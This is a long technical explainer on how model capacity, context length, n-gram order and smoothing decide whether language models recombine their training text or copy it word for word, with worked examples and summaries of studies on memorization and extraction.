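# How Model Capacity and Context Length Affect Whether Generative Models Generalize or Repeat Their Training Data

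## What memorization, generalization, capacity and context length mean

A generative language model is a program that continues text. Its developers train it on a large body of writing to predict the next word from the words before it. It then writes by repeatedly predicting a word and adding it to the text. Much of its output is new, but it occasionally repeats a passage of its training text word for word, sometimes for pages. Researchers who study memorization want to know when a model writes something new and when it repeats its training text, and their answers often involve the size of the model and the amount of preceding text it takes into account.

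The first Harry Potter novel opens with Mr. and Mrs. Dursley, who are proud to say that they are "perfectly normal". If a model is given that sentence up to those two words as its prompt (the text it has to continue), it might add "and had the tidy lawn to show for it", which makes a decent new sentence, or "thank you very much", which is what J. K. Rowling wrote. According to a blog post from the Stanford AI Lab, most models with around seven billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) have memorized the original sentence. Both continuations are good English and fit the prompt, so something else must determine which one the model writes.

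### How predictions become text

Models work on tokens, which are words or parts of words. For every token in its vocabulary, a model computes a score for how well that token would follow the text so far. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by the total of the results, so that the probabilities add up to one. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives an example with a four-word vocabulary. After "So long and thanks for", the scores 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5 become probabilities of 0.44 for "all", 0.33 for "the", 0.15 for "your" and 0.08 for "that".

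The probability of a whole passage is the product of these next-token probabilities, each one computed from the prompt plus all the tokens already written. For a prompt p and a continuation of m tokens:

P(y₁ … yₘ | p) = P(y₁ | p) × P(y₂ | p, y₁) × … × P(yₘ | p, y₁ … yₘ₋₁)

The product shrinks fast. Suppose a model gives each correct token of a fifty-token passage a probability of 0.5, which is a good guess for any single word. It will then produce the whole passage about once in 10¹⁵ tries. At 0.9 per token the odds improve to about one in two hundred, and at 0.99 the exact passage comes out about 60% of the time. A long exact quotation therefore needs near-certainty at almost every step. (The logarithm of the same product, counted in bits, is what compression theory uses to measure how much a model has stored.)

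Decoding is the step that picks a token from the model's probability distribution. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so the same model with the same prompt writes the same text every time. Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to its probability, so in the toy case it picks "all" 44% of the time and "that" 8% of the time. Jurafsky and Martin write that greedy text tends to be generic and repetitive, while plain sampling picks odd, improbable words often enough to spoil sentences. Most systems use something in between. Temperature sampling divides the scores by a number, the temperature, before the softmax, and a temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of "all" from 0.44 to 0.59. Top-k sampling draws only from the k most probable tokens.

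The choice of decoding method can determine whether a stored passage appears in a model's output. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, gave Llama 1 13B, a 13-billion-parameter model from Meta, a passage from *The Great Gatsby* to continue. Under top-k sampling with k set to 40, Fitzgerald's exact wording had a probability of 0.1431, and a slightly different wording had 0.1477. Greedy decoding produced the slightly different wording, so someone who tested the model only that way would conclude that it does not reproduce the passage. Sampling would produce the exact words about one time in seven, with an almost four-in-five chance of at least one exact copy in ten tries. Together with another near-copy, which had a probability of 0.0671, these versions would make up more than a third of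 all samples.

Researchers disagree somewhat about how much the choice of decoding method matters in general. In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) used greedy decoding and judged the choice unimportant, since beam search, which keeps many candidate continuations at once, recovered only slightly more text. The survey *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* by Xiong, Zhao and colleagues (2025) cites later work in which randomized decoding nearly doubled the leakage. Both findings are probably right, because beam search still looks for the most probable answer, whereas repeated sampling eventually produces the second and third most probable ones too.

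### Remembering a passage and being able to produce it

Verbatim memorization is the storage of a specific training passage, such that the model gives its exact wording a probability too high for general predictability to explain. Generalization is what a model has learned about the process that produced its data, and it helps on data the model never saw. The first definition excludes general predictability because a model can produce a training passage without having stored it. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a training text that contains the question "What is 2¹⁰⁰?" and its answer, 1267650600228229401496703205376. A model that later prints those 31 digits may have stored the line, or it may have learned to multiply, in which case it could have printed them without ever seeing the line. Asking for 2¹⁰¹ would distinguish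 the two models, unless that answer was also in the training text.

This happens with ordinary text too. The Stanford researchers prompted Pythia 6.9B, an open research model, with part of a list of medical abbreviations, and it completed the list exactly as it appeared in a training document. That sequence occurred only once in the training data, but a copy of the model saved before training reached the document produced the same completion, so the model could complete the list without having seen the document.

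A model can both memorize and generalize. The essay *Memorization vs. generalization in deep learning* collects evidence that neural networks often learn the common pattern in their data and also store the exceptions, using the pattern when a new input isn't close to a stored case. Storing exceptions can even protect the pattern, because a network that stores penguins separately doesn't have to distort what it has learned about birds to fit them. The Dursley sentence shows the same mixture within one quotation. When the Stanford group altered the model's internal state at different words, they found that the token "thank" depended on the name "Dursley" in the prompt, while "much" depended only on the preceding words "very" and "thank". The model drew on the book for part of the line and on general knowledge of how English phrases end for the rest.

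Extraction is narrower than memorization and means getting the model to output the memorized passage. Carlini and colleagues call a string extractable with k tokens of context if some k-token text precedes it in the training data and the model, prompted with that text, produces the string by greedy decoding. In their example, the training data contain "My phone number is 555-6789". If the model completes the first four words with the number, the number is extractable with four words of context. Many later papers build on this definition.

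A model can memorize a passage and still be very unlikely to generate it. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) measured the probability that Llama 3.1 70B, a larger Meta model, would generate overlapping fifty-token stretches of *The Da Vinci Code*. They compared the results with those for a newer book by the same author, published too late for the model to have seen it. By that standard, the model had memorized 68.5% of the novel. Yet only 12.3% of the novel consisted of stretches that a person would have a 95% chance of extracting word for word within 100,000 attempts. The weakest memorized stretches had a probability of around 10⁻²¹. That is still higher than anything in the unseen book, so it counts as evidence of memorization. But at a thousand attempts a second, it would take nearly seven times the age of the universe to extract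 such a stretch. A failed extraction is therefore no evidence that a text was missing from the training data, as *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) points out.

### Three things called context length

The phrase "context length" has at least three meanings in this literature, and a good deal of confusion comes from sliding between them.

The oldest meaning of context length comes from n-gram models, which predict the next token from counts of what followed the last n − 1 tokens in the training text. The model's builder sets this number of tokens, called the order k, in advance. A model of order 2 given a 500-word prompt uses only the last two words. Raising the order makes copying more likely, and Papadopoulos, Roy and Pachet (2014) found in *Avoiding Plagiarism in Markov Sequence Generation* that the copied runs can be much longer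 than the order.

The context window is the largest number of tokens a model can take into account at once. It too is a design decision, but in a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, it only limits which tokens can influence the next one. Training determines how much influence each part of the window has. The third meaning, prompt length, is the number of tokens someone gives a trained model before it continues. It can change with every use without changing the model.

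A longer window does not by itself produce copying. In *Positional Fragility in LLMs*, Xu, Solergibert i Llaquet and colleagues (2025) trained models with a window of 8,192 tokens on a mixture of web text and repeated book excerpts. Given fifty tokens of an excerpt it had seen often enough, their largest model could recite the next 8,000 without an error. The Apertus team (2025), which built an open model family, also planted book excerpts in the training data, then tested versions with windows of about 64,000 tokens. They found no verbatim recall for prompts of 50 to 5,000 tokens and excerpts repeated up to 128 times. This shows that a model with a very long window can recite none of the planted text, but it does not isolate the effect of window size. The Apertus team also used a training method that skips some tokens so that the model never trains on a complete passage.

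The effect of a longer prompt depends on what the extra tokens are. Carlini and colleagues roughly doubled the share of passages that their largest model completed exactly by lengthening the stretch of training text in the prompt from 50 to 450 tokens. In *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?*, Satvaty, Sharafi and colleagues (2026) found that in three newer models, too, a continuation became more probable when the prompt included more of the original passage. But when they put another document in front of the passage, they more often pushed a continuation below their cut-off for extraction than lifted one above it. Xu and colleagues found that the effect also depended on where in a training segment the prompt came from. When it came from the very start, longer prompts lowered recall in their smaller models; when it came from further in, longer prompts raised it.

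A model's context also includes the tokens it has already generated. When a model reciting a passage predicts the hundredth token, it can use the prompt and the ninety-nine correct tokens before it. This is one reason a short prompt can produce a very long quotation.

### Capacity

A model's capacity is, informally, its number of parameters times the bits of training data each parameter can hold. Capacity matters because models are small compared with their training data. Morris and colleagues give the example of a model with 8 billion parameters, about 32 gigabytes on disk, trained on 15 trillion tokens, or about 7 terabytes. The training text is some two hundred times the size of the model, so the model can store at most a fraction of it word for word.

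The measured number of bits stored per parameter varies between studies. Morris and colleagues put it at about 3.6 for the GPT-style models they trained on random data, while *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports less than 0.8 for a different family of transformers. These figures are the most that models stored under one training method, and another method might get them to store more. Capacity is also distinct from how many times a model must see a passage to memorize it, though larger models do better on both. *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (2026) describes models that, after practice at memorizing random sequences, need to see a new one fewer times to memorize it.

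### Where the evidence comes from

Evidence on these questions comes from theory, controlled training experiments and measurements of released models. Theory can show exactly what a counting model or a compressor must do, but it cannot establish that a transformer does the same. In controlled training, researchers build the training data themselves and change one thing at a time, so they can identify causes, but an effect found in a model with a few million or a few billion parameters may not be as strong in a far larger one. Measurements of released models cover the systems people use, but size, data and training recipe usually change together from one model to the next, which makes their effects hard to separate. Where a developer keeps the training data secret, outsiders often cannot check whether a given passage was in it.

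## Counting models: how n-gram order turns recombination into copying

Even a counting model small enough to build by hand can both generate new text and repeat its training text. An order-1 model predicts each token from only the one before it. If the training text is ABRACADABRA and each letter is a token, A is followed by B twice, C once and D once, and the final A has no successor. B is always followed by R, and C, D and R are always followed by A. Dividing each count by the total for the preceding letter gives the probabilities.

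| Preceding letter | Possible next letters, with probabilities |
|---|---|
| A | B (0.5), C (0.25), D (0.25) |
| B | R (1) |
| C | A (1) |
| D | A (1) |
| R | A (1) |

To generate text, the model takes a starting letter, draws the next letter from that letter's row, then repeats this with the new letter. Papadopoulos and Roy, who use this example, point out that the model can produce ABRADABRACA, which is not in the training text. It can never produce ABRACADABA, because no B in the training text is immediately followed by an A.

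In this model, only A can be followed by more than one letter, so the probability of the new string, starting from A, is 0.5 × 0.25 × 0.5 × 0.25, or 1/64. The probability of ABRACADABRA is 0.5 × 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.5, also 1/64, so the model is as likely to generate the rearrangement as the original.

An n-gram model of any order can reproduce its training text, because it has counted every step in that text at least once and so gives the whole text a nonzero probability. Aamir and Bodily show this in *Implementation of an Anti-Plagiarism Constraint Model for Sequence Generation Systems*, where an order-1 model trained on KALIKIMAKA can write LIMA and MALI, and also KALIKIMAKA. Raising the order changes how many other strings the model can write.

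At order 2, ABRACADABRA contains seven contexts (AB, BR, RA, AC, CA, AD and DA), and each is followed by only one letter. Started with AB, the model writes ABRACADABRA and then repeats CADABRA endlessly, because C is the only letter that follows RA in the training text. Greedy decoding and random sampling produce the same output at any temperature, because each context's only next letter has probability 1.

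### The Eugene Onegin experiment

Papadopoulos and Roy ran the same kind of model on words, using an English translation of Pushkin's verse novel *Eugene Onegin*. Andrei Markov had used the Russian text in his pioneering studies of these models, which are often called Markov chains. The translation has 32,719 words, 6,919 of them distinct. They generated a few hundred sequences at orders from 1 to 6 and measured the longest run of words in each that also occurs in the poem.

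| Order | Lower quartile | Median longest copy (words) | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 6 | 9 | 13 |
| 4 | 28 | 45 | 65 |
| 5 | 77 | 78 | 79 |
| 6 | 78 | 78 | 79 |

Between order 2 and order 5, the output changes from fragments of the poem to continuous copying of it. The quartiles at orders 5 and 6 are so close together that the copies probably filled each generated sequence. If so, 78 words is only the length at which generation stopped.

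The table's median copied run of 2 words at order 2 makes sense only if the program sometimes fell back on a single word of context or measured the runs differently, because a model that always uses its full two-word context copies at least three words at a time. Low-order models can still copy long runs. Papadopoulos, Pachet and Roy's *Generating non-plagiaristic Markov sequences with max order Sampling* reports copied runs of up to 22 words at order 2 in 30-word sequences generated from the same poem. One order-1 sample contained the seven-word run "that rogue, backbiter, pantaloon, bribe-taker, glutton and". A word as rare as "backbiter" probably has only one successor in the poem, so it alone determines the next word.

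Copied passages can be longer than the model's order because a context that occurs only once is likely to lead to another that occurs only once. Suppose an order-3 model has just written three words that occur together only once in the poem, so it has to add the word that follows them there. Its context is now the second, third and fourth words of the same passage, which probably also occur together only once, so it adds the fifth. The copying continues until the model reaches three words that also occur elsewhere in the poem with a different next word. Experimenters with computer-composed music had noticed such long copies by 1957.

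### Where contexts become unique

The order at which this happens depends on how long the training text is and how predictable it is. Let N be its length in tokens and h its entropy rate, the average information per token, in bits, that remains once the preceding text is known. Each token multiplies the probability of a typical run by about 2^(−h), so a typical run of k tokens has a probability of about 2^(−hk). In a text of N tokens it should turn up about N × 2^(−hk) times. That number falls to one at

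k* = log₂(N) / h

A typical context shorter than k* tokens occurs several times in the training data, usually followed by different tokens, so the model can sample from several continuations. Once the context is longer than k*, it typically occurs only once, which leaves the model a single continuation to reproduce. The change is abrupt because each extra token of context divides the expected count by 2^h.

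For *Eugene Onegin*, log₂(32,719) is almost exactly 15. Dębowski (2016), in *Maximal Repetition and Zero Entropy Rate*, puts the entropy rate of natural language at about one bit per character, or about 5 bits for an English word of average length. Applying this figure to the poem is an assumption, because the experiment didn't measure the poem's entropy rate. Dividing 15 by 5 gives a threshold of order 3, which is where the copies start to lengthen. The same figure gives a rough idea of how fast they should grow. A typical context should occur about 32 times at order 2 and about once at order 3. At order 4 it has about one chance in 32 of occurring a second time, so the model should meet an alternative about every thirty words, and at order 5 about every thousand. The observed median at order 4 was 45 words. The agreement is good, but it doesn't single out 5 bits as the right value, because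 4 bits would put the threshold at 3.75 and 6 bits at 2.5.

The formula comes from the theory of data compression. Wyner and Ziv (1989), in *Some asymptotic properties of the entropy of a stationary ergodic data source*, analysed the Lempel-Ziv method, which shortens a file by replacing passages with pointers to earlier copies and saves more when those copies are longer. They showed that the longest match between the upcoming text and the previous n symbols grows like log₂(n)/h, with large departures from that value becoming less likely as n increases. Ornstein and Weiss later proved the stronger result that the ratio of match length to log₂(n) converges to 1/h for almost every individual sequence. Both results assume that the source's statistics don't change over time and that any sufficiently long sample shows them in full, which is at best roughly true of language.

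Counts stop being good estimates at the same threshold. *Entropy and the Consistent Estimation of Joint Distributions* (Marton and Shields, 1994) proves that for a broad class of sources, the frequencies of k-token runs approach their true probabilities as the text grows, provided k stays slightly below log₂(n)/h. It also proves that the frequencies fail to converge when k is slightly above that value. The table therefore generalizes below the threshold, because it describes the process that produced the text, but above the threshold it mostly describes one particular text.

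*Relative Entropy and Statistics* (2008) gives samples of text generated by letter-level models trained on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which has 8,149 characters without its punctuation. At order 2 the model writes near-words such as "frentery" and "efornitity". At order 4 most of the words are real but the sentences make no sense ("no one is the right to choose of the detent"). At order 9 it joins intact pieces of the Declaration, such as "tribunals for acts violating the fundamental rights". The paper's cut-off for reliable estimation is stricter than k* because it replaces the entropy rate with the logarithm of the alphabet's size, as if every string of letters were equally likely, and then halves the result. For the Declaration, this cut-off is between one and two letters.

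A modern training corpus is much longer, but the threshold grows only with the logarithm of corpus length. For 15 trillion tokens, log₂(N) is about 43.8. If the entropy rate is 2 bits per token, again an assumption, contexts become unique at about 22 tokens.

A measurement on real text suggests that even this is too high. Liu, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Infini-gram*, built a search engine for corpora of trillions of tokens and used it on a collection of 360 billion. They took documents from outside the collection and removed material from the collection that overlapped heavily with them. For each token in these documents, they found the longest stretch of immediately preceding text that also occurs in the collection. Counting the predicted token, the median length was 7 tokens and the mean 9.1, while the formula would give about 19 at 2 bits per token.

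The mean corresponds to about 4.2 bits per token. One likely reason this is higher than the entropy rate is that the entropy rate measures the uncertainty left after all the preceding text, while a seven-token context omits most of that text. At 4.2 bits, the threshold for 15 trillion tokens drops to about ten tokens.

Liu and colleagues also found that for more than half of all tokens, the longest matching context had only one known continuation, which was the token the human author had written 75% of the time. Copying a unique continuation is therefore usually a good prediction. But a plain counting model gives that continuation a probability of 1, so in the other 25% of cases it gives the token the author wrote a probability of 0. Smoothing addresses this problem.

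The threshold k* describes typical contexts, but language has many atypical ones. Dębowski examined 35 texts in English, French and German and found that the longest repeated passage grows roughly as the cube of log n, whereas in randomly shuffled characters it grows at close to log n. At a million characters, the curves fitted to Shakespeare's plays give a longest repeat of about 94 characters, against about 10 for the same characters shuffled. Names, set phrases and quotations much longer than k* can therefore appear in several places. A high-order model can switch from one source passage to another at these points, so its output need not be a single unbroken copy.

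### What a counting model stores

The capacity of a counting model is the number of counts it stores, which grows with both the n-gram order and the size of the corpus. The 6,919 different words of *Eugene Onegin* could form about 330 billion three-word contexts, but the poem contains fewer than 33,000. At low orders, many positions in the text share an entry, so the table summarizes the text, but once the order is high enough that nearly every position has its own entry, the table amounts to a copy of the text in another format.

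For modern corpora, an n-gram table can be larger than the text it was built from. Liu and colleagues estimate that a table of every five-token run in a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens would take 28 terabytes, while the corpus takes about 2.8 terabytes at two bytes per token. Longer runs would make the table larger still, and their full collection of 5 trillion tokens contains at least 2 quadrillion distinct runs of all lengths.

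The team avoided the table by keeping the text itself, along with a list of all its positions sorted by the text that follows each one. All occurrences of a phrase are next to each other in this list, so a computer can count them by finding the first and the last. This takes 7 bytes per token whatever the n-gram order, and the entire training text is still on disk, so the model can use contexts of any length. A counting model never runs short of capacity the way a neural network with a fixed number of parameters does.

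### Setting a limit on copying

Choosing a lower order makes long copies rarer but still possible, so Papadopoulos and Roy developed a separate limit on the output, the maximum-order constraint. The program still learns which tokens follow each run of k tokens, but it may not write any run of L tokens that occurs in the training text. For ABRACADABRA with k = 1 and L = 4, the forbidden runs are ABRA, BRAC, RACA, ACAD, CADA, ADAB and DABR. The string ABRADABRACA does not occur in the training text, but it contains five of these runs, so it is rejected. RADADACAB contains none of them, so it is allowed.

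A program can't enforce this limit by rejecting bad words as they come up, because it may already have reached a point where every known successor completes a forbidden run. The researchers instead build a map of permitted paths in advance. Each point on the map records how much of a forbidden run the text has just produced, and the map leaves out any step that would complete one. Building the map for *Eugene Onegin* takes about 200 milliseconds. Walking through it at random makes some sentences too common and others too rare, so Papadopoulos and colleagues later added a method that weights each step by the total probability of all the permitted ways to finish. The output then has the original model's probabilities, restricted to the permitted sequences.

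The constraint removes more sequences at order 3 than at order 2. At order 3, forbidding copies of five words leaves no 20-word sequences, and somewhat looser limits leave fewer than 1% of the possible sequences. Forbidding copies of nine words left 29 sequences, and an unconstrained order-3 model would write one of them about once in 10²² attempts. At order 2, with copies of six words or more forbidden, the model could still write at length, in sentences such as "He failed to understand and took deep in gloom and mist." About half of the copied runs in that sample were five words long, the longest the limit allowed.

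Papadopoulos and Roy found the same in music. An order-2 model trained on songs by the French film composer Michel Legrand wrote a melody with chords, and more than half of it repeated an existing sequence of Legrand's. With a maximum order of 6, no copied passage lasted two bars. In both cases the order k stayed small, which limited how much context the model learned from, but controlling how much the model copied required a separate limit.

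### The right statistics with the least dependence on the source

Information theorists have studied a more general version of the problem, called universal simulation. In *On universal simulation of information sources using training data*, Merhav and Weinberger (2004) consider a generator that receives random bits and a training sequence from an unknown source of a known kind, such as a model of order k. The generator has to produce a new sequence with exactly the source's probabilities, while keeping the mutual information between the two sequences (the number of bits that either one gives about the other) as small as possible. Without the second requirement, the generator could simply return the training sequence, which is already a sample from the source.

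The solution is to pick at random among all sequences with the same transition counts as the training sequence. For ABRACADABRA at order 1, the text leaves A and returns to it four times: twice through BRA, once through CA and once through DA. Any ordering of these four loops has the same counts, which makes twelve possible strings, including ABRADABRACA and the original. A random pick preserves every order-1 statistic and reproduces the original one time in twelve. At order 2, only the original has the same counts, so the pick always reproduces it.

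In *Twice-Universal Simulation of Markov Sources and Individual Sequences*, Martín, Merhav and colleagues extend the method to sources of unknown order. They show that a generator required to produce the right statistics at every order at once could return only the training sequence. They instead estimate the order from the data and match the counts only up to that order, which introduces errors that become exponentially rare as the text gets longer.

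Some dependence on the training text always remains, about (m/2) × log₂(n)/n bits per token, where n is the length of the text and m is the number of probabilities the model has to estimate. For the Declaration of Human Rights, with its 27 characters, an order-1 model has 702 free probabilities, and the formula gives about 0.56 bits per letter. An order-2 model has 18,954, more than there are letters in the text, and the formula gives 15 bits per letter. This is impossible, since a choice among 27 characters carries less than 5 bits. The text is far too short for the formula to apply at order 2.

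A generator also needs randomness to produce new text. Merhav and Weinberger showed that it needs at least h random bits per token to make its output nearly independent of the training sequence. A counting model above its threshold uses almost none, because it nearly always has only one possible next token. *Universal Delay–Limited Simulation*, by Merhav, Seroussi and Weinberger, describes a case in which random bits don't help. If a generator for independent symbols must write a symbol as soon as it reads one, and its counts must always match the input's, it can only copy what it reads.

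### What counting predicts for larger models

Counting gives a prediction to test on other kinds of model. As the context grows, output should change from recombination to copying over a few tokens, at a length that depends on the size and entropy of the training text. For 15 trillion tokens of training text, the change should come at a context of between 10 and 22 tokens. More data should move it very little. A thousand times as much text adds about 10 bits to log₂(N), which is 5 tokens of context at 2 bits per token and fewer than 3 at 4.2 bits.

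These lengths are tiny compared with modern context windows. The Apertus models were tested with windows of about 64,000 tokens, roughly three thousand times the higher estimate. A plain counting model with a window that long would continue almost any passage from its training text word for word, and it would have no counts for a prompt of that length that the training text did not contain.

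## Smoothing: how a counting model treats contexts it has seen once

A plain counting model gives probability 0 to every continuation that its training text does not contain. Chen and Goodman (1998), in *An Empirical Study of Smoothing Techniques for Language Modeling*, give an example with three training sentences: "John read Moby Dick", "Mary read a different book" and "She read a book by Cher". An order-1 model gives "John read a book" a probability of about 0.06 and "Cher read a book" a probability of 0. "Cher" occurs only at the end of the third sentence, so the count for "Cher read" is zero, which makes the product of the word probabilities zero. In speech recognition, which was then the main use for these models, a sentence with probability 0 can never become the transcription, however clear the recording.

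Raw counts also overestimate the probability of continuations that appear in training. Goodman (2001), in *A Bit of Progress in Language Modeling*, gives the example of a training text that contains "party on" 20 times, followed once by "Stan Chen's birthday" and never by "Tuesday". Raw counts give "Stan" a probability of 1 in 20 and "Tuesday" zero. Smoothing moves some probability from continuations seen in training to unseen ones. It was meant to improve predictions on new text, but it also determines how closely a model follows a passage that appeared once in its training data.

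### From Good-Turing to Kneser-Ney

The simplest smoothing method adds one to every count. In the three-sentence example, this raises the probability of "Cher read a book" to 0.00003 and lowers that of "John read a book" to 0.0001. But it takes far too much probability from the seen continuations. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, the continuation recorded for a context seen once would get a probability of 2 in 50,001.

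The Good-Turing estimate uses the data to decide how much to take. Let n_r be the number of different n-grams (runs of n tokens) that occur exactly r times in a training text with N n-grams in all. An n-gram seen r times then gets the adjusted count

r* = (r + 1) × n_(r+1) / n_r

and the unseen n-grams together get a probability of n₁/N. Every n-gram that occurs once was new when it appeared, so the share of such n-grams is a fair estimate of how often the next one will be new.

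The three sentences contain 18 word pairs, counting sentence beginnings and ends. Sixteen occur once, and "read a" occurs twice. Good-Turing therefore reserves 16/18 of the probability for unseen pairs and cuts a count of 1 to 0.125 (2 × 1/16). It also cuts the count of "read a" to zero, because no pair occurs three times. Practical versions avoid this by adjusting only small counts, which many pairs share.

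Katz back-off, which long served as a standard method, uses these adjusted counts for continuations the model has seen and a shorter context for the rest. If u is the context and u′ is the same context without its earliest token, then

P(w | u) = r*(uw) / c(u) if w followed u in training, and α(u) × P(w | u′) otherwise

where c(u) is the number of times u occurs and α(u) makes the probabilities add up to one. The shorter context has no influence on a continuation with a count of even 1.

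Absolute discounting replaces the Good-Turing formula with a single subtraction. *Kneser-Ney Smoothing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a textbook appendix, explains it with a measurement by Church and Gale, who counted word pairs in 22 million words of newswire and then counted the same pairs in another 22 million words.

| Count in the first 22 million words | Average count in the next 22 million |
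|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000027 |
| 1 | 0.448 |
| 2 | 1.25 |
| 3 | 2.24 |
| 4 | 3.23 |
| 9 | 8.26 |

From a count of 2 upward, the second column is about 0.75 lower than the first. Absolute discounting therefore subtracts a fixed discount D from every count and gives the proceeds to the shorter context:

P(w | u) = max(c(uw) − D, 0) / c(u) + λ(u) × P(w | u′)

Here λ(u) is D times the number of different tokens that followed u, divided by c(u). A common estimate of D is n₁/(n₁ + 2n₂). Unlike Katz back-off, this formula interpolates, so the shorter context contributes to every prediction, even for continuations the model has seen.

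Interpolated Kneser-Ney smoothing keeps the formula but changes the counts for the shorter contexts. Jurafsky and Martin give the example "I can't see without my reading", where "glasses" is a far better next word than "Kong". "Kong" may be the more frequent word, but it nearly always follows "Hong". Kneser-Ney counts how many different tokens precede a word instead of how often the word occurs, so "Kong" gets a low score.

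In the three-sentence text, "read" follows three different words, and there are 17 different word pairs. With D = 0.75, the probability of "read" after "Cher" is 0.75 × 3/17, or about 0.13, compared with 0 from the raw counts. The probability that the sentence ends after "Cher", the only outcome seen in the text, drops from 1 to 0.25 + 0.13 = 0.38.

### How much a longer context helps

To compare the methods, researchers measure held-out loss, the average number of bits per word that a model needs to encode text it did not train on. Perplexity is 2 raised to that number, and for both measures lower is better. Goodman trained models on between 100,000 and about 280 million words of business news, with n-grams from 1 to 10 words long and also 20. (A 20-gram model has order 19.)

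Katz smoothing did best near trigrams and got worse at higher orders. As the order rises, more of the counts are ones, which back-off methods handle badly because they use the poor estimate from the longer context and ignore the shorter one. Kneser-Ney kept improving or held level up to 20-grams, but the gains were small. With 100,000 words of training text, it levelled off at trigrams. With 280 million words, going from 4-grams to 5-grams lowered cross-entropy by 0.06 bits per word, 6-grams lowered it by another 0.02 and 7-grams by another 0.01. A reduction of 0.02 bits lowers perplexity by less than 1.5%.

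These plateaus fall roughly where contexts become unique. At 5 bits per word, the threshold formula from the theory of counting models gives about 3.3 words of context for the small corpus and 5.6 for the large one. The observed plateaus correspond to contexts of two words for the small corpus and five or six for the large one.

Chelba, Norouzi and Bengio (2017), in *N-gram Language Modeling using Recurrent Neural Network Estimation*, found the same pattern on the Penn Treebank, a standard collection with about a million words of training text. Katz smoothing had a perplexity of 167 with 5-grams and 182 with 9-grams, while Kneser-Ney had 143 with both. They traced this to how seldom a long n-gram from the test text also occurs in the training text, which means a model rarely uses its longest contexts on new text. The training text contained 42% of the trigrams in the test text, 8.6% of the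 5-grams and 2% of the 9-grams.

### What smoothing does to copying

When a model recites a training passage, it uses its longest contexts at every token. The calculation below applies the Kneser-Ney formula to a passage that occurs once in the training text. The calculation does not come from any of the works named here.

Suppose a context u occurs once, followed by w. Its count is 1 and only one token has followed it, so the formula reduces to

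P(w | u) = (1 − D) + D × P(w | u′)

The probability of leaving the passage, 1 − P(w | u), is therefore D times the same probability for the shorter context. If that context also occurs once, the step repeats. (Kneser-Ney counts different preceding tokens at the shorter lengths, but a context that occurs once has only one.) After L lengths at which the context is unique,

P(w | u) = 1 − D^L × (1 − p)

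where p is the prediction from the contexts below those lengths.

This example uses D = 0.75, treats p as negligible and assumes that every context of three or more tokens in the passage is unique. A 5-gram model uses contexts of up to four tokens, so L is 2, while a 20-gram model uses contexts of up to 19, so L is 17. If the prompt contains enough of the passage to fill the context, random sampling continues the passage exactly for 50 tokens with the following probabilities.

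| Model | L | Probability of each recorded token | Probability of all 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5-gram | 2 | 0.44 | 10⁻¹⁸ |
| 7-gram | 4 | 0.68 | 5 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 10-gram | 7 | 0.87 | 0.0008 |
| 15-gram | 12 | 0.97 | 0.20 |
| 20-gram | 17 | 0.992 | 0.69 |

The 5-gram model will never produce the passage in practice, and the 20-gram model usually will. Setting p to 0.1 instead of zero raises the 5-gram model's chance only to about 5 × 10⁻¹⁶. Yet the two models would have nearly the same held-out loss, since almost all of the gain from longer contexts in Goodman's tests came before 7-grams. In the Penn Treebank test, Kneser-Ney had the same perplexity with 5-grams and 9-grams, but by the formula the chance of the 50-token copy is 10⁻¹⁸ with 5-grams and about 6 × 10⁻⁵ with 9-grams. Held-out loss can therefore stay flat while copying rises steeply, and a developer who watches only the loss would not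 notice.

The figures depend heavily on D. At D = 0.9 the 20-gram model copies the 50 tokens about once in 9,000 tries, and at D = 0.5 it almost always does. They also depend on the decoding method. In the 5-gram model the recorded token has a probability of 0.44, so greedy decoding picks it unless the two-token context gives some other token a probability above 0.78. Greedy decoding would make the 5-gram model reproduce much of the passage, although sampling almost never would.

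Repetition also matters. If the training text contains ten identical copies of the passage, the count at the longest length is 10, and the chance of leaving the passage at each token falls to a tenth of what it was with one copy. The 5-gram model's chance of producing all 50 tokens rises from 10⁻¹⁸ to about 1 in 18.

Katz back-off, by contrast, never combines the evidence from several context lengths. If a context was seen once, its recorded continuation gets a probability equal to the adjusted count of 1. With Church and Gale's figure of 0.448, which comes from word pairs, the 50-token copy has a probability of about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸, and raising the order doesn't increase it. Longer runs are less likely to recur, so the true probability at high orders is probably lower still.

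### Models with no limit on context

Kneser-Ney smoothing began as a practical recipe. *A Hierarchical Bayesian Language Model Based On Pitman-Yor Processes* (Teh, 2006) later gave a theoretical explanation for its success. It assumes that the words that follow a context should resemble those that follow the same context without its earliest word. The model expresses this with a Pitman-Yor process, which generates a few very common words and many rare ones, as in real text.

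To choose a word after context u, the process either reuses an earlier draw or takes a new one from the distribution for the shorter context u′. If c words have followed u and they came from t separate draws, the probability of reusing a draw that has produced c_k words is (c_k − d)/(θ + c), and the probability of taking a new draw is (θ + d × t)/(θ + c). The parameter d is a discount like D, and a larger θ makes the process use the shorter context more often. If θ is zero and all occurrences of a word after u count as one draw, the model makes exactly the same predictions as interpolated Kneser-Ney.

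Teh tested trigram models on 14 million words of news. Interpolated Kneser-Ney had a perplexity of 116.7 and the full Pitman-Yor model 114.3. A variant of Kneser-Ney with separate discounts for counts of one, two, and three or more had 113.6. A model with d set to zero, which makes rare words too rare, had 140.5. All four used the same two words of context, and most of the differences between the Kneser-Ney and Pitman-Yor methods came from words that were rare in the test text.

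Wood, Gasthaus and colleagues (2011), in *The Sequence Memoizer*, removed the limit on order, so their model predicts each token from all the tokens before it. Nearly every long context occurs only once, but the model doesn't overfit badly because it combines the prediction from each long context with predictions from shorter ones. The discount determines how much the shorter contexts contribute.

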